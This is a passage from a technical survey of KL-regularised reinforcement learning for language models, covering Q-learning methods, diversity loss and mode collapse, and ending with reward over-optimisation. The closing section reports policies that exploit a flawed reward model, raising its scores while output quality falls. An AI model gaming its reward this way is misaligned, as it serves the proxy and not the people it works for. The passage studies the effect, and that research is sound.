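$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

The second term resembles the penalty that Schulman and colleagues tested in place of clipping, but with its arguments reversed. A more cautious update of the Q-values therefore acts as a stronger penalty for leaving the previous policy. The two coefficients are equal at $\alpha=0.5$, but Brown and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ in all their experiments, which makes the second coefficient zero. Their policy's steps therefore can't have stayed small for the reason the theorem gives, and probably did so because the number of gradient updates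 on each batch was limited.

Experiments compared KLQ with PPO on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using TL;DR summaries and the Anthropic-HH dialogue data. Each run generated 75,000 texts. Both methods took 5 hours 16 minutes on TL;DR, and their times on HH differed by two minutes. They showed similar trade-offs between reward and KL and reached similar final rewards, although KLQ sometimes lagged on HH. The settings came from a PPO implementation, so KLQ might improve if tuned separately.

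A language model judge preferred KLQ's answers to PPO's at every value of $\beta$ on both datasets. But each comparison used only 32 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. A win rate based on 32 independent prompts has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are wide. KLQ's consistent lead is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of an advantage over PPO.

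### One equation for the whole answer

Many methods skip the token level and use path consistency only from the prompt to the end of the text:

$$V(x)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The value $V(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, but it is unknown, so each method has to learn it, estimate it or remove it.

Direct reward optimisation (DRO), which Richemond and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns $V(x)$ with a second network and minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. According to Clavier and colleagues, DRO needs the second network because sharing parameters between the policy and the value network hurt its results.

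Trajectory balance gives the same equation. It comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a given weight. If the weight is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the method learns the normalising constant $Z$, where $\log Z=V(x)/\beta$, and reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the policy's probability and the normalised weight. Up to a constant factor, this squared difference is Schulman's $k_2$ with $\pi^*$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *$f$-Trajectory Balance* (2026) builds on the fact that the gradient of $k_2$ on fresh samples is the gradient of a KL divergence, and notes that the same loss can also be used on texts from other sources.

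Contrastive policy gradient removes $V(x)$ by subtracting the equation for one answer from the equation for another. With $R(x,y)$ again standing for the reward after the KL charge, its loss is

$$\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y')\big)^2.$$

For By and Ay at $\beta=1$, the rewards differ by 1, and so do the log ratios under $\pi^*$ (1.232 and 0.232), so the loss is zero. DPO uses the same subtraction but is not given the rewards, so it relies on a preference model to turn the choice between two answers into information about the difference between their rewards.

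Clavier and colleagues built a case in which preference labels are misleading. Three options had rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, with a uniform reference and $\beta=0.5$, so the optimal probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. ShiQ and contrastive policy gradient found the optimum even though the training data came mostly from the worst option. DPO didn't, because the simulated labeller always chose the option with the higher reward, and under DPO's preference model a choice that never varies implies an infinite difference in reward.

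A loss on whole answers can still assign credit to single tokens. If the only reward comes at the end, the value of a prefix is $V(x)$ plus $\beta$ times the sum of the policy's log ratios so far. For B at $\beta=1$, that is $0.7675+0.1870=0.9545$, which matches the backward calculation. Cohen and colleagues define their Q-values this way, so the values satisfy the Bellman equation and path consistency for any policy. Training therefore only has to make the value at the end of each text match its reward.

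### Learning from old samples at larger scale

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the whole-answer equation to reasoning models. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) introduced A*-PO, which estimates $V(x)$ before training starts. It samples several answers to each prompt from the reference model and averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over them. During training, it needs only one new answer per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group.

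Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, adapted this method to out-of-date samples. In asynchronous training, the copy of the model that generates texts lags behind the one being updated. The two copies also run on different software, which can give different probabilities to the same text even when the weights are identical. GRPO corrects for this with importance weights, which add noise. The new method, OAPL, uses the generating copy as the reference policy and fits

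$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\hat V(x),\qquad \hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta},$$

by least squares on groups of $G$ answers. Every so often, it copies the trained weights to the generating copy and discards the old texts. The penalty therefore applies only to the distance from the latest copy, and nothing ties the model to its original version.

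OAPL scored higher than GRPO with importance weights on three sets of competition mathematics problems. On programming problems, it matched or beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with a modified GRPO, while generating about a third as many training texts. The copy of the model that generated the texts was up to 400 gradient updates behind the copy being trained. Ritter and colleagues list Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model among systems that use a similar squared loss, but with a different baseline in place of $\hat V(x)$.

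That baseline matters when training on old samples. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves, for a broad class of updates, that the optimal policy stays a stable solution only if the update either weights whole texts by importance ratios or combines a KL penalty with a baseline equal to the optimal soft value. In the four-text example, suppose all samples come from the reference, $\beta$ is 0.25, and the baseline is the reference's average reward, 0.5. The policy that minimises the squared error then writes By 46% of the time and Ay 47%. With the correct baseline of 1.44, it would write By 95% of the time.

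Estimating $V(x)$ from a small group of answers also works poorly when successes are rare. With $\beta=0.1$ and a problem that the generating policy solves 1% of the time, a group of eight answers usually contains no success, and the method learns nothing from it. If one answer succeeds, $\hat V$ is 0.79 instead of the true 0.54. With a group of $G$ answers, the target for any answer is at most $G$ times its old probability. The successful answer's target is therefore only eight times its old probability, whereas the optimal policy would make it about 100 times as likely.

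This caution may help. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) finds that methods without importance weights can have a more conservative target than the tilted distribution, especially for answers with high advantages and at small $\beta$. It also notes that the implementations of A*-PO and OAPL use a larger $\beta$ to compute advantages than to weight the log ratio. A larger $\beta$ moves $\hat V$ towards the average reward, which makes the target less extreme, as in the calculation for the four texts. The good results of these methods therefore do not simply confirm the theory that motivated them.

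### Steering a frozen model

Other methods leave the language model unchanged and train a smaller network to estimate the values $Q$. During generation, they multiply the model's probability for each candidate token by $e^{Q/\beta}$ and rescale the results to sum to one. In Q♯, Zhou and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter value model to steer a 70-billion-parameter language model this way.

To collect training data, the program generates the start of each text with the steered model, switches to the reference model at a random position, and records the final reward. The steered model generates the start so that the value network is trained on the kind of prefixes it will be given in use. The reference model generates the rest because soft values are averages over its completions. With 0/1 rewards, the value network only has to learn the probability that the reference model succeeds from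 each prefix.

Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on a puzzle in which several paths lead away from a central point and the model has to write the one that reaches a given goal. Ordinary training teaches the model to guess the first step and then follow that path, which succeeds once in $d$ attempts if there are $d$ paths. REINFORCE and RPO, two common methods that retrain the policy, never rose above that rate, while Q♯ came close to perfect accuracy. Controlled decoding, an earlier method that steers by average reward instead of the soft value, also came close. For 0/1 rewards, the two quantities rank tokens in the same order, so the puzzle is stronger evidence for steering by values in general than for using soft values. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Q♯ did better than controlled decoding in both accuracy and KL.

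*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also gathers new texts from the steered model, but lets the model finish them. Its value network learns the average reward of those texts. In the four-text example at $\beta=1$, the exact average under the reference model is 0.5 after either A or B, so the first round gives no reason to prefer B. After one round of steering, the averages rise to 0.731 after A and 1.422 after B, and the second round chooses B 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the optimal policy. It chooses B too often because the average reward leaves out the KL penalty. Even so, after two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the steered model's replies to the original model's in 77.5% of multi-turn dialogues.

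Steering has the drawback of requiring two models for every reply. Scoring every next token would be slow, so Liu and colleagues score only the most likely tokens, or choose among blocks of several tokens at a time. Clavier and colleagues designed ShiQ partly to avoid this extra computation during generation.

### Q-values as probabilities

*Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) addresses the mismatch between logits and Q-values by training the model's probabilities, rather than its logits, to represent Q-values, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Supervised training raises the log-probability of each token in the data. Q-SFT weights that log-probability by an estimate of the token's Q-value and spreads the remaining weight evenly over the other tokens. If a token appears 20% of the time in the data and leads to success 60% of the time, its learned probability is about 0.12.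 Dividing by 0.2 recovers the 0.6, which the method then uses to update its Q-value estimate for the preceding token.

The Q-values here are ordinary ones, which assume the best possible choice at every later step. The KL penalty enters only during generation, which multiplies the probabilities of a second model, trained to imitate the data, by $e^{p/\beta}$, where $p$ is the learned probability. Because $p$ depends on how common a move is, this step favours common moves. A move with a Q-value of 0.9 that appears 1% of the time gets a $p$ of about 0.009, while one with a Q-value of 0.3 that appears half the time gets 0.15. Clavier and colleagues point out that the method isn't guaranteed to find the optimal policy even in the ideal case.

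Hong and colleagues tested Q-SFT on tasks with many turns, mostly with a 345-million-parameter GPT-2. ILQL is an earlier Q-learning method that adds new value outputs to the language model. Higher scores are better, and the scores for Wordle and Twenty Questions subtract a point for every wrong guess:

| Method | Chess | Wordle | Twenty Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the data | 0.11 | −3.81 | −17.3 |
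| ILQL | 0.09 | −2.08 | −14.2 |
| Q-SFT | 0.15 | −2.11 | −13.1 |

The recorded games of Twenty Questions had an average score of −17.3, and a model trained to imitate them had the same average. Q-SFT, trained on the same games, needed about four fewer questions. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.55 for imitation. These results show the main attraction of Q-learning for text: it can use a fixed collection of mediocre conversations to train a better policy than imitation would. But the models were very small, even for 2024.

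### Why do policy gradients still dominate?

In February 2026, Zhang and Ba described the predominance of REINFORCE and its descendants, including PPO and GRPO, as perhaps surprising. One reason for this predominance is that policy-gradient methods do not need meaningful Q-values, so they can start from a pretrained model without the corrections described in this section. GRPO does not need a value network either. Q-learning needs some advantage to justify its added complexity, but KLQ and PPO achieved about the same rewards in a comparison where both used fresh samples.

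The potential gain depends on the time and resources needed to collect new samples. Clavier and colleagues describe sampling as very resource-intensive, while Brown and colleagues kept KLQ on-policy because they think generating text is not usually the bottleneck. They can both be right, because a small model can write short summaries quickly, but samples that involve long reasoning, slow tools or conversations with real people take much longer to collect.

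Training on fresh samples also corrects mistakes that don't show up in old data. Suppose a dataset contains only the texts Ax and Ay. At $\beta=1$, a policy could generate Bx 99% of the time and divide the remaining 1% between Ax and Ay in the right proportion. With a learned value of 4.71 for the prompt, the squared error is zero on every text in the dataset, yet the policy almost always gets a reward of 0. Starting from the reference makes this less likely, but the loss doesn't rule it out. An on-policy method would sample Bx almost immediately and lower its probability.

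Q-learning could help most in multi-turn tasks, where samples take a lot of resources to collect and rewards can arrive along the way. But the user's or tool's replies in these tasks can be random, and Clavier and colleagues note that such random transitions bias their loss. When a search returns a useful page by chance, training can reduce the squared error by raising the probability of whatever the model wrote next, even though the model did not cause the good result. Their function-calling test was too small to show how much this bias matters.

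Neither Clavier and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues compared their methods with GRPO on long reasoning problems, so there is little basis for replacing GRPO with token-level Q-learning on those problems. The strongest results against GRPO come from OAPL, which uses the soft value of the prompt but no token-level Q-values. For large models, the whole-answer equation has so far been more useful than a Q-value for every token, and its advantage is clearest when the samples are old.

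## Does the penalty keep the model's outputs diverse?

A KL penalty often slows the loss of diversity during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't guarantee diverse outputs. The tilted distribution may be narrow, the network may be unable to represent it, or training may end at a narrower distribution. Researchers who blame reverse KL for repetitive models often have different causes in mind, so they recommend different remedies.

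Even a highly accurate model can be very repetitive. When d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph-colouring problems, all 1,024 of its answers were valid. But eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

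Entropy is an easy measure of diversity to compute, but it also falls when a model stops making mistakes. In the earlier example, the four texts have reference probabilities of 0.3 for Ax, Ay and Bx and 0.1 for By. If Ay and By are correct, conditioning the reference on success lowers its entropy from 1.31 to 0.56 nats, even though Ay remains three times as likely as By. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) therefore warns against comparing the entropy of models whose accuracy differs.

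Another common measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. It rises with accuracy as well as variety. To separate the two, d'Aliberti and colleagues built tasks in which a program identifies which solution the model found, and measured the probability that two correct answers differ. In the four-text example, this probability is 0.375 both before and after conditioning on success, so by this measure conditioning does not reduce diversity.

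### When the target is narrow

Textbooks often call the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p)$, "mode-seeking" and the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|\pi)$, "mass-covering". When a single bell curve $\pi$ is fitted to a distribution $p$ with two humps, minimising the reverse KL puts the curve over one hump, while minimising the forward KL stretches it across both. This example restricts $\pi$ to a single hump, so it does not show that a reverse KL penalty makes language models repetitive or that a forward one would fix this.

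GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reject this inference. The two divergences give different results for the bell curve because it can't match two humps. A model flexible enough to match $p$ covers both humps whichever divergence is minimised, since both are zero when it matches $p$. The result then depends on the shape of the target, which in reinforcement learning depends on the rewards, the reference policy and $\beta$ as well as the penalty's direction.

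Small values of $\beta$ make the tilted distribution narrow whenever rewards differ. If two texts are equally likely under the reference, a reward difference of 0.1 at $\beta=0.001$ makes the better one about $10^{43}$ times as likely under the tilted distribution. The optimum under a forward penalty is less extreme, but when Ay has a reward of 1 and By has a reward of 2, it would still give Ay a probability of only 0.0003 at $\beta=0.001$.

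When two texts differ in both reward and reference probability, one value of $\beta$ makes them equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a small problem with two good answers. The first had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and the second had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two should be equally likely at $\beta=0.25/1.90\approx0.13$, and the more likely answer under the trained policy changed from the first to the second between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$. As $\beta$ moves away from the balancing value in either direction, one answer quickly comes to dominate.

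*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. It correctly proves that the optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability, but a nonzero probability can be so small, for example $10^{-43}$, that no user will ever see the answer.

When rewards are equal, as they are for all correct answers to a maths problem, both directions of the penalty preserve the reference's proportions, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference makes one correct proof a thousand times as likely as another, so does the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target diverse only if all high-reward texts have a high probability, so by their definition this target isn't diverse. But the objective has only kept an imbalance that was already in the reference, and "designed to mode collapse" is a strong description of that.

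Their own experiment suggests that the target isn't the whole explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They used an ordinary penalty at several values of $\beta$, and all but one run ended up producing only 1s or only 2s. Most settled on 1, which was likelier under the original model. The optimal policy would have kept the original odds, so it would still have written 2 some of the time. The runs that settled on 2 ended up with the number that the optimal policy would have written less often.

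### Changing the target

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. It sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor $z$ the good answer with the highest reference probability. Every answer $y$ above the threshold then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

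while answers below it keep their old rewards. The bonus for an unlikely answer exactly offsets its low reference probability. With the original rewards of the four texts, a threshold of 1 and $\beta=0.25$, Ay is the anchor. The reward of By changes from 2 to 1.27, and each of the two has a probability of 0.49 under the new target. Under the old one, By had 0.95.

In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to write both numbers about equally often without losing correctness. On open-ended chat prompts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 3.88 functionally distinct answers per prompt after ordinary training, 4.14 with MARA and a reverse penalty, and 4.62 with MARA and a forward penalty. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the last is a noticeable gain. A measure based on the meaning of the answers showed no gain, and every trained model scored below the original. In molecule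 design, MARA found 4 to 12% more high-scoring molecules within a fixed budget, with about the same structural variety.

MARA also has a drawback in principle: the reference no longer affects the target among texts above the threshold. A correct proof followed by a paragraph of gibberish would be as likely as the proof alone, and there are vastly more ways to write the gibberish. Training that starts from the reference and stops early may never get near such texts. Even then, making every text equally likely doesn't make every idea equally likely, so someone still has to decide which differences between texts count.

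### When the model can't represent the target

The ideal target for a 0/1 reward is the reference model conditioned on success. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid\text{success}))$ is infinite for every ordinary language model, because such a model gives failures some probability. It is infinite whether the model fails once in a billion attempts or every time, so it can't guide training toward fewer failures.

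A positive $\beta$ makes the target's divergence finite, but small values create another problem if the network can't represent the target. For two policies with success rates $s$ and $s'$, the difference in the objective is

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=(s'-s)-\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, any advantage in success rate eventually outweighs any difference in KL. Dymetman illustrates this with five texts, three of them correct. One policy closely follows the conditioned reference but fails 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single correct text and fails only 2% of the time. Calculating the two KL divergences shows that the second policy has the higher $J$ for any $\beta$ below 0.064. A policy that matched the conditioned reference exactly would beat both, but the network has to be able to produce it.

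The penalty may not keep outputs diverse, because the conditioned reference can be hard to match. To follow it one token at a time, a model must multiply each token's reference probability by the factor by which that token changes the chance of success. This requires knowing, at every prefix, how often the reference would go on to succeed. For a hard maths problem, that can be as difficult as solving it. A model can memorise one correct answer without knowing any of this. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checkers, no ordinary language model can match the conditioned reference.

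A network that can't predict which attempts will succeed can turn a small difference in success rate between methods into a large difference in how often it uses them. Suppose a problem can be solved by two methods, equally common under the reference, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. If the policy could drop every failing attempt, it would use them in a ratio of about 9 to 8 at small $\beta$. If it can only choose between the methods, each method's success rate acts as its reward, and the optimal ratio is $e^{0.1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=0.1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

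In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group texts into strategies, sets of texts whose probabilities tend to rise or fall together during training, and give each strategy a fixed reward. They prove that if the gap between the best two rewards is large enough relative to $\beta$, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy. This holds for a KL penalty and for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two. In their experiments, accuracy eventually dropped abruptly in GRPO runs with either penalty and in runs without one. However, the theorem doesn't cover strategies with equal rewards, and its condition always fails when $\beta$ is large enough.

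Preserving variety can reduce accuracy, as Dymetman shows in an example with three-token texts. Training a restricted network at small $\beta$ collapsed onto a single correct text. He also computed the policy that the same network would reach by minimising the forward KL from the conditioned reference. That policy was far closer to this target, with a forward KL of 1.0 nats instead of 6.3, but it produced a correct text only 39% of the time, barely above the reference's 35%. When a network can't represent the target, the choice of KL direction is a trade-off between variety and accuracy.

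### When training overshoots

Diversity can also disappear when the target is broad and the network can represent it. Give each of the four texts its own logit, let Ay and By earn 1 and the others 0, and follow the exact gradient of the expected reward with no penalty. The logit of text $y$ then changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big).$$

Ay is three times as common as By, so it receives three times the push, although the rewards are equal. Its lead grows, and so does the difference in the push. Solving the equations gives these values:

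| Success rate | Odds of Ay to By | Probability that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 3 | 0.375 |
| 90% | 12.7 | 0.135 |
| 99% | 60 | 0.032 |
| Conditioned reference | 3 | 0.375 |

A KL penalty opposes this drift, but only weakly when $\beta$ is small. If someone switched on the penalty when the success rate reached 90%, the odds would keep growing unless $\beta$ exceeded about 0.2. The penalty would eventually restore the 3-to-1 odds, after the failures had nearly vanished and the reward no longer favoured Ay, but real runs may stop long before then.

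Collapse also adds little to the KL penalty. The conditioned reference is 0.92 nats from the reference, and a policy that always writes Ay is 1.20 nats away. At $\beta=0.01$, dropping By altogether increases the penalty by 0.003 in units of reward, a difference that sampling noise can easily hide.

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) trace the problem to maximising expected reward. They argue that a KL penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse but doesn't remove it, so $\beta$ needs careful tuning. Their fix divides each reward by the policy's probability of reaching that outcome, so that a common answer's smaller reward offsets its more frequent updates. The KL penalty can then be used just to keep the policy near the reference.

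D'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three algorithms on five tasks, and it lost solution diversity in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On programming problems, the original model solved 73 of 128 held-out prompts in more than one way. After training, it did so for as few as 22. Their explanation is that a solution that becomes rare seldom appears in a batch, so training seldom has a chance to reinforce it.

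Random drift also reduces diversity. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a random graph of 100 nodes. They prove that a policy gradient with 0/1 rewards drives the probability of wrong paths on the training problems towards zero. But the variety of correct paths fell throughout training, even after the model reached 100% training accuracy. At that point every sampled path gets a reward of 1, so each update makes the path just sampled slightly more likely. These changes cancel out on average, but chance still moves the policy towards one path, and once the others are rare, the model seldom samples them.

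This last stage depends on the algorithm. The loss that Wang and colleagues analyse subtracts no baseline from the reward. GRPO compares each answer's reward with those of its group, so when every answer in a group succeeds, the reward contributes nothing to the gradient.

They also show that a KL term explicitly preserves diversity but reduces accuracy. With a reasonably capable starting model, the extra diversity can improve results on new problems. The tilted distribution illustrates the loss of accuracy. If the reference succeeds 40% of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.5$ still fails 17% of the time.

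Q-learning avoided this trade-off in their setting. They rewarded individual steps and trained each move's logit to equal its reward plus the highest logit at the next step. Two moves that lead to the goal then have the same value, so the model chooses them equally often. The result is for small graphs and uses a hard maximum instead of the soft value.

### Approaching the target from the other side

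Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced distributional control in 2021. The method minimises the forward KL from a chosen target distribution to the policy. One of its targets is the reference model conditioned on the text being correct. Dymetman points out that the forward KL is finite for this target, because it averages only over correct texts and the policy gives each of them some probability.

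Writing $p$ for the target, the gradient that training follows is

$$-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right].$$

The right-hand side looks like an ordinary policy gradient with $p(y)/\pi(y)$ as the reward. Suppose the policy produces Ay 98% of the time and By 2%, while the target is 75% and 25%. Ay has a weight of 0.77 and By a weight of 12.5, whereas under a 0/1 reward both would have a weight of 1. An answer's weight falls as the policy produces it more often, which prevents a common answer from taking all the probability.

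In 2022, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues compared this approach with reward maximisation and proved that KL-regularised training also matches a distribution. Its target is the tilted distribution, so the two approaches differ in the direction of the KL divergence and often in the target.

Training with the forward KL is difficult when success is rare, because it needs either samples from the target or weights like 12.5 that make the gradient noisy. Kruszewski and colleagues (2026), in work described by co-author Dymetman, use a family of divergences that lies between the forward and reverse KL. Settings closer to the reverse KL gave more accurate but less diverse answers.

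Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, apply a forward KL more selectively, using it only on prompts the original model already solves nearly every time. They identify these prompts before training by sampling eight answers to each prompt from the original model. On the prompts they select, training raises the probability of the original model's correct answers, which amounts to supervised training on those answers. They call this a rehearsal mechanism. On all other prompts, training maximises the reward with no penalty. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the forward KL.

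*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) builds a target distribution from the answers sampled for a prompt, giving more weight to those with higher rewards, and approximates the forward KL from that target. The remedy of d'Aliberti and colleagues is replay, which stores one verified answer for each solution the model discovers and trains the model on all of them equally. Apart from an adjustment for length, this minimises the forward KL from a uniform distribution over the stored answers.

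Much of the disagreement about "forward" and "reverse" disappears once both distributions are named:

| Method | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty | policy | reference |
| Whole KL-regularised objective | policy | tilted distribution |
| Forward penalty | reference | policy |
| Distributional control | chosen target, such as the conditioned reference | policy |
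| Li and colleagues (forward version) | reference's correct answers to mastered prompts | policy |
| *Beyond Mode Collapse* | reward-weighted group of samples | policy |
| Replay | uniform over stored solutions | policy |

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximising reward with a forward KL penalty isn't the same as minimising a forward KL from any fixed target. So a developer who gets a forward penalty from GRPO's $k_3$ term can't expect the coverage that distributional control aims for.

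In distillation, the target is the teacher model that the student learns to imitate. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* found that forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it for every teacher, whether the student trained on its own texts or on others. The textbook intuition seems to work here because a student rarely matches its teacher exactly.

### What experiments have measured

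Li and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of penalties. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on the Bird dataset, then tested it on Bird, on a second query dataset called Spider, and on six sets of maths problems. The first column below gives accuracy when the model always picks its most likely token. The maths column averages pass@k scores, with $k$ between 8 and 64.

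| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Maths, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no KL | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL on mastered prompts | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon on mastered prompts | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

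All five trained models solved fewer Bird problems in 16 attempts than the original model did, although their single answers were much better. On the training task, reverse KL preserved as much of the original's 16-attempt performance as forward KL did, and more than training with no penalty. On maths, which the training didn't cover, reverse KL did worst and forward KL showed no loss.

When Li and colleagues trained on maths instead, the effect of reverse KL depended on the model. Llama's average pass@k was 49.6 with reverse KL, 51.8 with GRPO and no penalty, and 54.4 with forward KL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 68.0, 67.7 and 70.4. Before training, Llama scored 55.1 and Qwen 65.4, so every method lowered Llama's average and raised Qwen's.

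They conclude that reverse KL speeds up the loss of diversity, but the results for Bird and for Qwen don't support such a general claim. Their forward version also differs from the standard penalty in ways other than direction, since it uses only correct answers and acts only on prompts the model has mastered. The choice of prompts matters too, as another of their tests shows. When they applied the Jensen–Shannon term only to the 692 prompts that the original model solved eight times out of eight, pass@16 on Bird was 73.5 and single-answer accuracy was 61.4. Applying it to all 8,958 prompts raised pass@16 to 76.6, higher than the original model's, but lowered single-answer accuracy to 57.4.

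Several studies find that a small reverse KL penalty slows the loss of entropy compared with no penalty. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 E4B on database queries. Without a penalty, entropy collapsed within about 40 steps and accuracy stopped improving soon afterwards. A small penalty that was applied early in training and then faded out slowed the decline, and accuracy kept rising for longer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models with signals computed from their own predictions, such as their certainty. A penalty with $\beta=0.005$ slowed the loss of entropy for all four reward signals tested on a 7-billion-parameter model.

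But the size of the KL is a poor measure of how much diversity remains. *ReCo* (2026) compared GRPO with a reweighted version on a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model. The two runs had KL values on a similar scale, but their final entropies were 0.041 for GRPO and 0.164 for the reweighted version. That fits the four-text calculation, where complete collapse onto the more likely answer added only 0.29 nats to the KL, so a developer who monitors only the KL could easily miss such a collapse.

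d'Aliberti and colleagues found that the effect of the penalty depends heavily on the task. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at a range of penalty strengths $\beta$ and compared the results with those from replay. A larger $\beta$ preserved more variety but lowered pass@8. The penalty did better than replay on the programming problems and on Pantry, a task about choosing ingredients under constraints, because the original model already had a wide range of solutions to preserve.

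However, at the same level of diversity, training with a KL penalty gave lower accuracy than training with replay, averaged over the three tasks where the original model's diversity could be measured. One possible reason is that a penalty strong enough to preserve diversity can also stop a weak model from learning the task. For a 0/1 reward and $\beta=0.3$, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of success by 28, so a model that starts by solving a problem once in a thousand attempts would reach a success rate of less than 3%.

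A penalty can preserve only the variety the reference already has, while replay can add solutions that were rare in the reference, if the model finds each one at least once during training.

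## Does the penalty stop the policy from exploiting the reward?

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can go in exploiting a flawed reward, but it penalises an exploit no more than a genuine improvement that is equally unlikely under the reference policy. The usual failure is called over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising during training while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. The reward model then gives high scores to texts that its labellers would reject, unlike the copied summaries of 2019, which the labellers preferred.

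### How quality falls as the reward rises

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies, each with a different $\beta$, against one early reward model and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Policies that had moved slightly from the reference policy produced better summaries. As policies moved further away, labellers liked their summaries less, although the reward model predicted the opposite, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

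One of the summarisation policies trained by Stiennon and colleagues ended 250 nats from its reference. Its summaries had at most about 48 tokens, so a typical token was at least 180 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, it wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The word "stubbornly" and the phrase "pls halp" recur in its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a secretive roommate. Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still give the rough gist of each post.

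Tracing the whole curve with human labels would have been very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured the gold score along the way.

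They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the gain in gold reward fitted

$$R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d).$$

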